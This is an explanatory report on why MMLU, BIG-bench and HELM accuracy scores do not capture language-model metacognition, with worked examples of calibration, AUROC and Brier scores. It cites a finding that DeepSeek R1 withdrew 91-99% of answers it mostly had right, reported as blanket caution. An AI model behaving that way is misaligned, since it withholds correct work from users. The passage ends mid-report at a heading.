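# Why MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM scores do not measure metacognition in language models

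## What would it mean for a language model to know what it knows?

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to control what one does next. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century, mostly through memory. For example, a student does both when she notices that she hasn't memorized a date and goes back to study it. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for something similar in large language models. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment.

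Much of what people hear about the quality of these models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Three became standard: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors; and HELM, a Stanford University project that runs many models through the same tests. Each is best known for a single score that people use to rank models, which depends mainly on how many answers are right.

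Suppose two models each answer a hundred questions and get eighty right, so both score 80%. The first reports full confidence in every answer, which leaves a user to check all of them or none. The second marks twenty-five answers as doubtful, and eighteen of its twenty errors are among them. Its user can check those twenty-five and accept the other seventy-five, of which only two are wrong.

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, which presents a set of tests for metacognition, Cacioli (2026) argues that a model with fewer right answers is often the more useful one if it flags its errors accurately. How often this is true depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can check the flagged answers.

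"Knowing" here means only what the second model does in the example, and implies nothing about conscious experience. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that a system could in principle have metacognition without being conscious.

### An object level and a meta level

The standard vocabulary for metacognition comes from *Metamemory*, in which the human memory researchers Nelson and Narens (1990) split a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling the capital of Australia. The meta level holds a model of the object level that tracks how the task is going. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates that model. In control, information flows from the meta level to the object level, where it can start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens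 compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. They treated monitoring as a logically separate component because speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end.

The meta level has a model of the object level, but not vice versa. Nelson and Narens did not count two department chairmen who exchange information about their departments as having a meta level, because neither is above the other.

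A student learning vocabulary follows this loop when she judges how well she has learned a word, compares that with the mastery she thinks the exam will demand, and either keeps studying the word or moves on to the next. The loop can operate even when such judgments are inaccurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item until they felt sure they would get it right on the test, but then recalled 49% of the items.

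In a language model, the object level is whatever computation produces the word "Canberra". The meta level is harder to identify. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) note that psychologists usually trace human confidence to a second representation, a reassessment of the one that produced the answer. They add that a language model may not form one unless prompted to. Most researchers therefore use the two levels to classify model behavior and leave open whether any part of the network corresponds to the meta level.

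Monitoring and control are separate flows, so either can occur without the other. Nelson and Narens illustrated monitoring without control with a time traveller who can watch history but not change it. A language model would be in the same position if it assigned lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones but gave every answer in the same confident tone. A lawn sprinkler on a timer has control without monitoring, because it waters the lawn on schedule even when it is raining.

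Some real models roughly match these cases. Cacioli let twenty models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it, a method from research on human memory. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on five sets of tasks, although it scored 100% on four of them. It exercised control often, but its withdrawals did not track its errors. Cacioli hesitates to call this a pure case of control without monitoring and interprets it as blanket caution caused by the long reasoning. At the other extreme, five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. Cacioli classes this pattern as consistent with monitoring without control. It is just as consistent with no monitoring, because a model with no information about its errors would also keep everything.

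A model's control behaviour, then, does not show what information reaches the meta level. One way to investigate this is to change the signal between them and see whether the behaviour changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, reports that a model declined fewer questions when researchers artificially boosted its internal confidence signal, and more when they suppressed it.

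### Four abilities under one name

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models; many papers apply the word to any model that rereads and revises its draft. Researchers use "self-knowledge" just as loosely, for at least four abilities, and evidence that a model has one is weak evidence that it has the others.

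A model can estimate whether an answer it has already given is correct. For example, it might answer "Canberra" and then give a 95% chance that the answer is right. Nelson and Narens called this retrospective monitoring.

A language model can also predict, before it answers a question, whether it will succeed. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a task in which the model first responds "yes" or "no" to whether it has the knowledge a question requires, then answers the question. Its self-assessment counts as accurate if it responds "yes" and answers correctly, or responds "no" and fails. A weakness of this scoring is that a model that responds "yes" every time and gets 90% of the questions right also scores 90% on self-assessment, without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't.

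Judging an answer afterwards and predicting success beforehand may be separate skills. In people, even the different kinds of advance judgement correlate only loosely with one another, as Nelson and Narens observed. The evidence for models is thin. Across the twenty models Cacioli tested, a measure of judging afterwards barely correlated with a measure of willingness to answer unaided (r = 0.17), but with so few models the true figure could lie anywhere from −0.29 to 0.57. Cacioli relies more on individual cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing its wrong answers rather than its right ones, yet it answered directly 98.6% of the time when it could take a hint or decline beforehand. The marking scheme may explain this. A right answer earned one mark without help and half a mark with a hint, while declining earned a quarter, so a model did best to answer directly whenever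 it had a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet averaged 0.91 marks per question.

A coarser ability is knowing which subjects one is weak in, for example that one is good at history but poor at organic chemistry. This is hard to test for two reasons. First, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*, a single overall self-rating cannot separate a general habit of rating oneself high from a real inability to judge one's performance. Only judgements collected question by question can do that. Second, nearly all models find the same subjects hard or easy. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in their capability test was specific to a particular model. When they asked models to predict their own results from a description of the test, the predictions barely correlated with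 the results (0.06), while the average results of other models correlated with them at 0.83. A model that correctly names chemistry as a weak subject may therefore be repeating something true of models in general.

Finally, a model can predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would abandon a correct answer when a user objects, or misuse a tool under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar tested this across nine evaluations and found that models' self-descriptions barely predicted their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. By contrast, Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*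 (2026) cites this experiment as evidence of privileged access. However, Binder and colleagues had trained the self-predicting models for the task, and Blandfort and Pawar also found that such training can teach narrow self-predictions while changing the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict.

Exam-style benchmarks consist largely of questions with a right answer. If evaluators also record the model's confidence in each answer, they can use these benchmarks to help assess whether it judges its answers well, foresees its failures and knows its weak subjects. From here on, this report focuses mainly on those abilities. Assessing how well a model predicts its own behavior requires a different kind of test.

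### Where a confidence figure comes from

Testing any of this requires some measure of how confident a model is, and researchers take it from four places.

One measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability the model assigns to a piece of text as it generates output. On a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the model assigns a probability to each letter, and a researcher with access to those probabilities can treat the one for the chosen letter as confidence. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters describe a method in which the model writes an answer, then the researcher asks it in a second prompt whether that answer is true and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false".

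Stated confidence is simpler to obtain. The researcher asks, and the model writes "70%" or "I'm not sure".

A researcher can measure a model's confidence without asking about it, by repeating a question and checking how often the answers agree. If the model answers "Canberra" eight times out of ten, its confidence in that answer is 80%. The drawback is that this takes ten runs instead of one. Steyvers and Peters remark that one theory of human confidence is similar, with people basing their confidence on how consistent the candidate answers they generate internally are.

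The remaining source is the model's choices, such as whether to bet on its answer, withdraw it or ask for a hint. The idea comes partly from research on animals, which cannot fill in a rating scale. A rat, for example, shows that it is surer of a decision by waiting longer for its food reward. Choices do not rely on self-report, but they reflect the appeal of the payoff as well as confidence, as with the marks for hints and refusals in Cacioli's test.

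Different measures of a model's confidence do not agree. Token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, according to Steyvers and Peters. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models tend not to express uncertainty, and that their direct statements are less informative than what an outsider can infer from probabilities or repeated answers. Even two choices about the same answer can conflict. On 32.6% of all items, DeepSeek R1 both withdrew its answer and bet that it was correct, according to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026).

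The probability a model assigns to the letter B is part of how it produces that letter, so in Nelson and Narens' terms it belongs to the object level, and it is the researcher who reads and uses it. This is one reason not to treat token probability as the model's true confidence and the stated figure as a bad copy. Another is that in the DeepMind and Princeton experiments, stated confidence helped to predict when a model would decline a question, beyond what the token probabilities predicted, even though it was the poorer guide to which answers were right. Stated confidence evidently carries some information of its own about what the model will do.

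### Calibration and sensitivity

A confidence figure, whatever its source, can be good in two ways. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, however high or low the figures are overall. A model can have either without the other. Both models below get 60% of their answers right.

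| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 99% | poor | perfect |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | perfect | none |

Model A's figures come from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Model A reports 99% confidence in every answer it gets wrong and in none that it gets right. Anyone who knows this can use the 99% to identify all its errors, but the number is absurd at face value. Model B resembles a weather forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on 60% of days. The forecast matches how often it rains but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

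Calibration also has a looser and a stricter version. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of research on people, explains that one can compare a person's estimate for a whole test with the result, or collect a confidence judgement for each item. A model can be calibrated in the looser sense but not the stricter one. For example, a model might give 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and get 70% right in each half. Its average confidence of 70% matches its overall accuracy, but it is overconfident by 20 points in the first half and underconfident by 20 points in the second.

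Most real models fall somewhere between A and B. Steyvers and Peters show results from a multiple-choice test of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. The model's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But it was also overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

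Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. An engineer with a record of past answers can relabel Model A's 99% as 0% and leave its 100% alone, which makes the model perfectly calibrated without changing its answers. Relabelling cannot help Model B, because its right and wrong answers carry the same label. Nelson and Narens quote earlier researchers on human judgement who considered the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "more fundamental" than calibration. Scaling down GPT-3.5's confidence scores could bring them into line with its accuracy, but it would not fix the pairs in which the wrong answer had the higher confidence.

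## What do MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM score, and did they ever score confidence?

MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM scores are, roughly, counts of right answers. Contrary to a common complaint, the benchmarks' original papers did measure confidence. All three analysed calibration, and the HELM paper also measured something close to metacognitive sensitivity. Those results never entered the scores used to rank models, and the HELM team stopped collecting them in 2023.

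### One MMLU question, from prompt to mark

By 2020, language models were matching people on new language tests within about a year of the tests' release. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues responded with a harder exam in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam, and sorted them into 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing at random earns about 25%. Online workers with no special training got 34.5% right, and the researchers estimated that experts would get 89.8%.

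One anatomy question asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are (A) anabolism, (B) catabolism, (C) tolerance and (D) homeostasis. The prompt begins "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy". Up to five solved anatomy questions follow to show the model the format. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or zero-shot if there are no examples. The prompt ends with the new question, its options and the word "Answer:".

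The evaluator reads the token probabilities of A, B, C and D, takes the most probable letter as the model's answer and checks it against the key.

For each question, the MMLU evaluator takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, then discards the probability. If the correct answer is D, a model that gives D 40% and each of the other letters 20% gets the same mark as one that gives D 97%. A model that gives C 97% gets no mark, and neither does one that only slightly favours C. The headline score is the percentage of letters that match the key. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored about 25%.

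### BIG-bench and its question about the unknown

BIG-bench's 204 tasks have no common format. They include guessing a film from a row of emoji and spotting fallacies in formal arguments. Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who introduced the benchmark in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, invited researchers to contribute tasks they expected to be hard for language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced HELM, describes BIG-bench as a collection of datasets, each with a standard metric, usually accuracy.

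The BIG-bench paper analysed calibration and found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but that calibration was still poor in absolute terms.

One task contributed to BIG-bench, Known Unknowns, comes closer to testing self-knowledge than anything in MMLU. It mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that nobody can answer, such as how many hairs Neil Armstrong had on his head when he landed on the moon. The model chooses between a specific answer and "Unknown". It can do well by recognising the kinds of fact that nobody records, without having to identify questions that other people can answer but it can't. Each choice is marked right or wrong, and "Unknown" is the right answer to the unanswerable questions.

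### HELM's grid of scenarios and metrics

Before HELM, some prominent models had not been tested on any of the same datasets. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same 16 core "scenarios", each of which combines a task, a type of text and a language. Nine of the scenarios, including MMLU, involve answering questions. The others include ranking search results, summarising news articles, judging whether a film review is positive and detecting toxic comments.

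HELM aims to measure seven things in each scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness to changes such as typos, fairness across groups and dialects, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. It measures calibration in every scenario except the two on summarising.

The original HELM had no overall score. Liang and colleagues argued that no single way of combining the results could reflect everyone's values and circumstances, although they granted that single numbers are useful for making decisions. They published how often each model beat the others on each metric, including a separate ranking for calibration. On accuracy, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons.

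### Are these tests of recall?

HELM tests more than recall, though people who say that such benchmarks overlook metacognition sometimes claim that they test nothing else. Its tasks include summarising articles, and some of its 26 more specialised scenarios test mathematical and logical reasoning.

The label is partly fair for MMLU. A question about the number of chromosomes in a human cell tests recall of a fact. But Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that the exam tests problem solving as well as knowledge, and their results partly support this. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were scientific or technical subjects that rely on calculation. GPT-3 could complete the list of rules for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. MMLU would not have revealed this weakness if it had tested only recall of such rules.

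*From Remembering to Metacognition* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives a more systematic answer. It classifies the questions in 23 benchmarks using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to describe what an exercise demands. The taxonomy has six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating, and four types of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive. A language model assigned each question a level and a type. For example, naming the vitamin involved in a chemical reaction counts as remembering a fact, and working out a patient's body mass index counts as applying a procedure.

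Most of the benchmarks concentrated on the lower levels of thinking, and metacognitive knowledge was nearly absent from all of them. MMLU ranked sixth of the 23 on one index of how evenly a benchmark spreads its questions over the categories, far above GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which came last. The classification did not include BIG-bench or HELM.

The labels deserve some caution. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of 800 against two other models and three human experts, and report agreement of 90% or more, but they counted labels up to one level apart as agreeing. Procedural and metacognitive knowledge are adjacent levels, so this check could not detect confusion between them.

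A larger problem is that the taxonomy counts some questions as metacognitive when they only test knowledge about metacognition. One of Zhang and colleagues' sample questions asks how you would critique your plan after getting a wrong answer. The options include blaming the problem for being too hard, repeating the same plan and identifying which parts of the plan led to errors. A model can pick the last of these because its training data includes a lot of advice about studying. It could answer perfectly without being able to tell which of its own answers are wrong.

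The type of question therefore matters less than the finding suggests. An evaluator can study monitoring even with simple recall questions, by comparing the model's confidence on those it gets right with its confidence on those it gets wrong. If the evaluator records only the letter the model chose, even questions that require deep analysis provide no information about monitoring. Zhang and colleagues call for metacognitive evaluation, but when they trained a small model on questions that require higher-level thinking, they judged the result by accuracy, reporting a rise from 76.1% to 81.6% on analysis questions.

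### What the MMLU paper found about GPT-3's confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their abstract that models "frequently do not know when they are wrong". To test this, for each subject they averaged the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to its chosen answer letters and compared that average with the percentage of questions it got right.

| | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's accuracy on MMLU | 37.7% | 43.9% |
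| Largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in a subject | 24 points | 14 points |
| Correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Seeing a few solved examples thus improved GPT-3's calibration as well as its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues called the zero-shot relationship between confidence and accuracy weak, and gaps of up to 24 points made the confidence figures unreliable as estimates of accuracy. Still, a correlation of 0.63 means that GPT-3 tended to be more confident in the subjects where it did better. This resembles knowing one's weak subjects, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the pattern may reflect how hard each subject is for models in general.

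Subject averages test calibration only loosely, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a subject. The researchers also used a stricter statistic, which compares confidence with accuracy among answers of similar confidence. For elementary mathematics in the zero-shot setting, the typical error was 19.4 points. Both statistics measure calibration, and the researchers did not report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

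"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also examines individual errors that GPT-3 made with high confidence. When asked how many chromosomes all human body cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Many of its other confident errors were likewise correct answers to slightly different questions. In such cases the model has the relevant fact but matches it to the wrong question. A monitor that checked only whether "23" and "chromosomes" belong together would miss the error.

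This analysis covered only one model in one paper. The main results table listed only accuracy, and that was the score developers later quoted when they released new models.

### What HELM found about calibration

HELM measured calibration routinely, mainly with expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group. An error of 0 means the two match in every group, and an error of 0.3 means they differ by 30 percentage points on average.

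The error varied widely, even for the same model. A Cohere model had an error of 0.06 on questions about stories. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, its error was 0.341, although it got 81.1% of the questions right. The most accurate model on HellaSwag, text-davinci-002, had an error of 0.286.

Across models, higher accuracy on HellaSwag went with worse calibration, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, more accurate models were better calibrated, and the correlation was also strong, above 0.8. Liang and colleagues found the contrast striking because they considered the two tests very similar. Nobody can therefore infer a model's calibration from its accuracy.

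The figures also depended on how the evaluator posed the question. In one method, the model sees all the options together and gives a letter, as in the anatomy example. In another, the evaluator attaches each option to the question separately and checks which combination the model assigns the highest probability. When the team switched from separate options to a lettered list on HellaSwag, the accuracy of Meta's OPT model fell from 79.1% to 30.2%. Calibration got worse for all six models in the comparison. A calibration score therefore describes a model together with a prompt format, and is weaker evidence about the model alone than a ranking implies.

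HELM's second approach was selective classification. The evaluator ranks a model's answers by probability and calculates accuracy on the top 10%, treating the rest as abstentions. The evaluator then repeats the calculation at every other cut-off, from a handful of answers to all of them, and averages the results. In the earlier example, two models each score 80%, but only the second marks its doubtful answers. Dropping those twenty-five answers raises the second model's accuracy to 97%. The first model is equally confident in every answer, so dropping some of them leaves its accuracy at about 80%.

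Liang and colleagues pointed out that this differs from calibration, since a model can rank questions by difficulty even when its probabilities are inaccurate. That ability is close to metacognitive sensitivity, but the average score also rises with plain accuracy because one of the cut-offs keeps every answer. HELM's results included these selective scores, the measure nearest to self-knowledge, from the beginning, but none of the 25 main findings that open the paper concerns them.

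### How the confidence scores disappeared

HELM's 2022 calibration figures were based on token probabilities. For five of the 30 models, the team could not get the probabilities that some scenarios required. The probabilities it got for AI21 Labs' models were incorrect. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" says that it does not report calibration for AI21's models for that reason, but elsewhere it describes them as very poorly calibrated, with errors of about 0.5 or more on several scenarios. Those errors may come from the company's interface rather than its models.

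Running HELM was also expensive. The first round took more than 17 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. In December 2023 the team released a smaller version, and Liang, Mai and colleagues explained the cuts in *HELM Lite*. They dropped robustness and fairness because both had risen and fallen with accuracy in the original results, so measuring them separately added little. They dropped calibration because many newer models did not reveal probabilities through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside programs use a model.

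HELM's own results had shown that accuracy could stand in for robustness and fairness, at least as the team had measured them, but not for calibration. The team dropped calibration because the companies that sold the models had stopped supplying the numbers needed to measure it.

Hidden probabilities explain why the old metric was dropped, but not why nothing replaced it, since an evaluator can ask a model for its confidence or repeat questions without seeing any probabilities. Repetition would have been a poor fit for a version designed to use little computation, which had already cut the number of runs from three to one. Asking for confidence takes much less computation, and other researchers have since done it on the same kinds of question.

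HELM Lite also added a single ranking, which the original HELM had avoided. Its leaderboard orders models by "mean win rate", the share of comparisons in which a model scores higher than another, averaged over the scenarios. These scores measure accuracy, and GPT-4 came first.

In May 2024, HELM made the same change to its scoring of MMLU. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, by Mai and Liang, announced a leaderboard covering all 57 subjects, where HELM had previously used five. HELM stopped using token probabilities to determine a model's answer and instead read the letter the model wrote, again because interfaces such as Anthropic's for Claude 3 did not provide probabilities. The evaluator therefore no longer receives a confidence figure, which the 2020 method had obtained but discarded.

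The new method also discouraged models from expressing doubt in words. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer "with only a single letter", which they needed for automatic marking. A model that follows this instruction cannot add that it is unsure, and one that replies "probably D, though I might be wrong" may lose the mark because of its format.

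At least one developer has used confidence to raise its accuracy score on MMLU. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in 2023, it reported 90.04% on MMLU using a method called "uncertainty routing", against 83.7% with ordinary few-shot prompting. With uncertainty routing, the model works through a question several times. If enough of the attempts agree, the system uses the majority answer. Otherwise it uses the answer the model would have given by default. Mai and Liang criticised Google for comparing the higher figure with a GPT-4 score obtained in the ordinary way. Agreement between attempts is a confidence signal, and acting on it is a form of control, although here engineers built the control around the model. The headline score reflects this use of confidence only through a few more right answers.

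### Little room left at the top

The highest score Mai and Liang reported in 2024 was 84.6%, for Claude 3 Opus. Leading models passed 90% the same year, above the 2020 estimate for experts, and MMLU scores now do little to distinguish the best models. Some of the remaining errors come from flawed questions. Gema and colleagues rechecked part of the exam in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error.

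Those faulty questions distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy. When the answer key is wrong and a model confidently gives the correct answer, the grading counts it as a confident mistake. If a model gets nearly everything right, such cases can make up a large part of its apparent errors and make its monitoring look worse than it is. Anyone reusing MMLU to study self-knowledge in the strongest models would have to correct the answer key first.

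BIG-bench went through a similar cycle. Researchers grouped 23 of its tasks on which models still trailed the average human rater into BIG-Bench Hard. By early 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on many of those tasks, so a team at Google DeepMind replaced each one with a harder version in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The best model scored 44.8% at launch, but that figure is now too old to show how much models can still improve on the benchmark. Each new set was harder for models but kept accuracy as the headline score.

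HELM can no longer bring calibration back. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on June 1, 2026, volunteers keep the software running but add no new features, and the leaderboards accept no new evaluations. The code remains free to copy and adapt, so another group could revive the old metrics for models whose probabilities are available.

### Did the old measures capture metacognition?

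When HELM measured calibration, its settings let the model generate only one token for an MMLU question, which is enough to give the letter of an answer but not to say how sure it was. The evaluator calculated calibration afterwards.

The same is true of selective classification. The model answers every question, and would give the same answers if nobody looked at the probabilities. The evaluator then sorts the answers by probability and sets aside the lower ones. Liang and colleagues write that the model "abstains" on these, but the evaluator fills the role of Nelson and Narens' meta level, both monitoring the answers and deciding which to withhold.

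A defender of these measures can reply that a usable internal signal is already a minimal form of monitoring. If a model assigns higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones, it carries information about its own accuracy, even if only outside software reads it. Liang and colleagues lean this way when they write that many models "can accurately assess which examples are more difficult". Such a signal is enough for some purposes, as in their example of a designer who has a person take over whenever a model is uncertain. A company that screens job applications could work this way, and it would make no difference to the applicants whether the model or the surrounding software had detected the uncertainty.

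The reply is right that the signal is real and useful, but its standard is easy to meet. A spam filter gives each message a probability of being spam, and it is usually right more often when that probability is near 0 or 100% than when it is near 50%. By that standard the filter monitors its own judgement, but few people would say it does. A low probability may also reflect the question more than the model's understanding of it, such as when two options are worded so similarly that anyone would hesitate between them.

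Stronger evidence would be that the model uses the signal, either by reporting it or by behaving differently when it is low. The Google DeepMind and Princeton researchers found such evidence when they altered a model's internal confidence and it declined more or fewer questions. They could observe this because their model was allowed to decline, whereas MMLU offers four answer choices and no "I don't know" option.

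## Why can accuracy not show self-knowledge, and which measures can?

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so it does not depend on the model's confidence. Two models that get the same questions right have the same accuracy, even if one is much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Collecting more accuracy figures does not measure self-knowledge. Scores for each of MMLU's 57 subjects give more detail about which questions a model gets right, but they don't show which answers it doubted.

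Accuracy does not determine self-knowledge, but the two may still be related. Height does not determine weight, for example, yet taller people tend to weigh more. More accurate models might tend to know themselves better, or worse, and we would have to measure both accuracy and self-knowledge to find out. Accuracy does limit how many errors a model can detect, since a model that gets every question right has none.

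### Three models with the same score

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and all get the same 70 right. They differ only in confidence.

| | Right answers | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence | Model C's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 questions | 54 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Other 40 questions | 16 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.90 |

If a user keeps only the 60 most confident answers from either Model A or Model C, 54 of them (90%) are right. Model B's confidence doesn't help in choosing which 60 to keep, so its user can only pick at random and expect 70% to be right.

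A company might instead have a person check every answer with confidence below 80%. With Model A, the person checks 40 answers and finds 24 of the 30 errors. With Model B, the person has to check all 100 answers. With Model C, the person checks none, so all 30 errors are missed. Models A and C rank their answers in the same order, but C's confidence scores are too high for the company's rule to work.

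The standard measures of confidence separate these cases in different ways.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the 60 most confident answers | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0 | 0.254 |
| AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is best) | 0.786 | 0.5 | 0.786 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.255 |
| – reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
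| – resolution (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| – uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, the statistic HELM used, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similarly confident answers, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Model A has no gap in either group. Model C is overconfident by 9 points on the first 60 questions and by 50 points on the other 40, so its error is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.254.

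Model B also gets a perfect 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its calibration error towards zero just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

The result can also depend on how the evaluator draws the groups. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 81% confidence and gets 89 right, then another 100 with 89% confidence and gets 81 right. With ten equal-width groups, all 200 answers fall between 80% and 90%, the two gaps cancel, and the error is 0. With twenty groups, it is 0.08. Grouping is harder still because models' stated confidence clusters on a few round numbers, which leaves most groups with few answers or none. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up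 between 78% and 92% of its responses.

Calibration error also makes sense only if the confidence score is meant as a probability of being right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that token probabilities need not have that meaning. A model that could write either "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra" splits its probability between the two wordings, so each has a lower probability than the answer they share.

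### AUROC

The usual measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The 78% figure for GPT-3.5 mentioned earlier is an AUROC of 0.78.

Model A has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the wrong one does in 16 × 6 = 96. The other 708 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.786. Model B's AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Model C has the same AUROC as Model A because only the order of the confidence figures matters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that no rescaling that preserves this order can change the AUROC.

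To draw the curve in the name, the evaluator takes every possible confidence threshold and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. For a threshold between Model A's two confidence levels, 77% of its right answers are above the threshold and only 20% of its wrong ones are.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the author of a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts, responds to both calibration and sensitivity. The evaluator counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared differences from the model's confidence:

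Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that each answer is right.

The score splits into three parts, which Fleming and Lau relate to measures of human metacognition:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

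Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so it measures miscalibration despite its name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. For Model A, resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.21 for all three models.

The parts of the Brier score are more informative than the total. Model C scores 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% confidence to every answer, yet its resolution is as good as Model A's. The total is also a poor way to compare models of different accuracy. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and reports 95% confidence in all of them scores 0.0475, far better than Model A, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

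### Which matters more?

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or sensitivity deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favour calibration and consider AUROC less useful for deployed models. They argue that if two models are both 90% accurate, the better calibrated one is more useful because it flags its errors. But Model B is perfectly calibrated and flags nothing. Flagging errors requires sensitivity, so their example is an argument for measuring sensitivity.

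Their argument about practical use is stronger. A person who sees a single answer from Model C, marked 90% confident, cannot know that such answers are right only 40% of the time. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) disagrees and advises anyone building a system that relies on confidence to choose the model with the more informative signal, even if its calibration is worse. This is good advice for a company that has a record of Model C's past answers to similar questions, since it can relabel 90% as 40%. Someone without such a record needs the model's stated confidence to be accurate already.

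### A real case of equal accuracy

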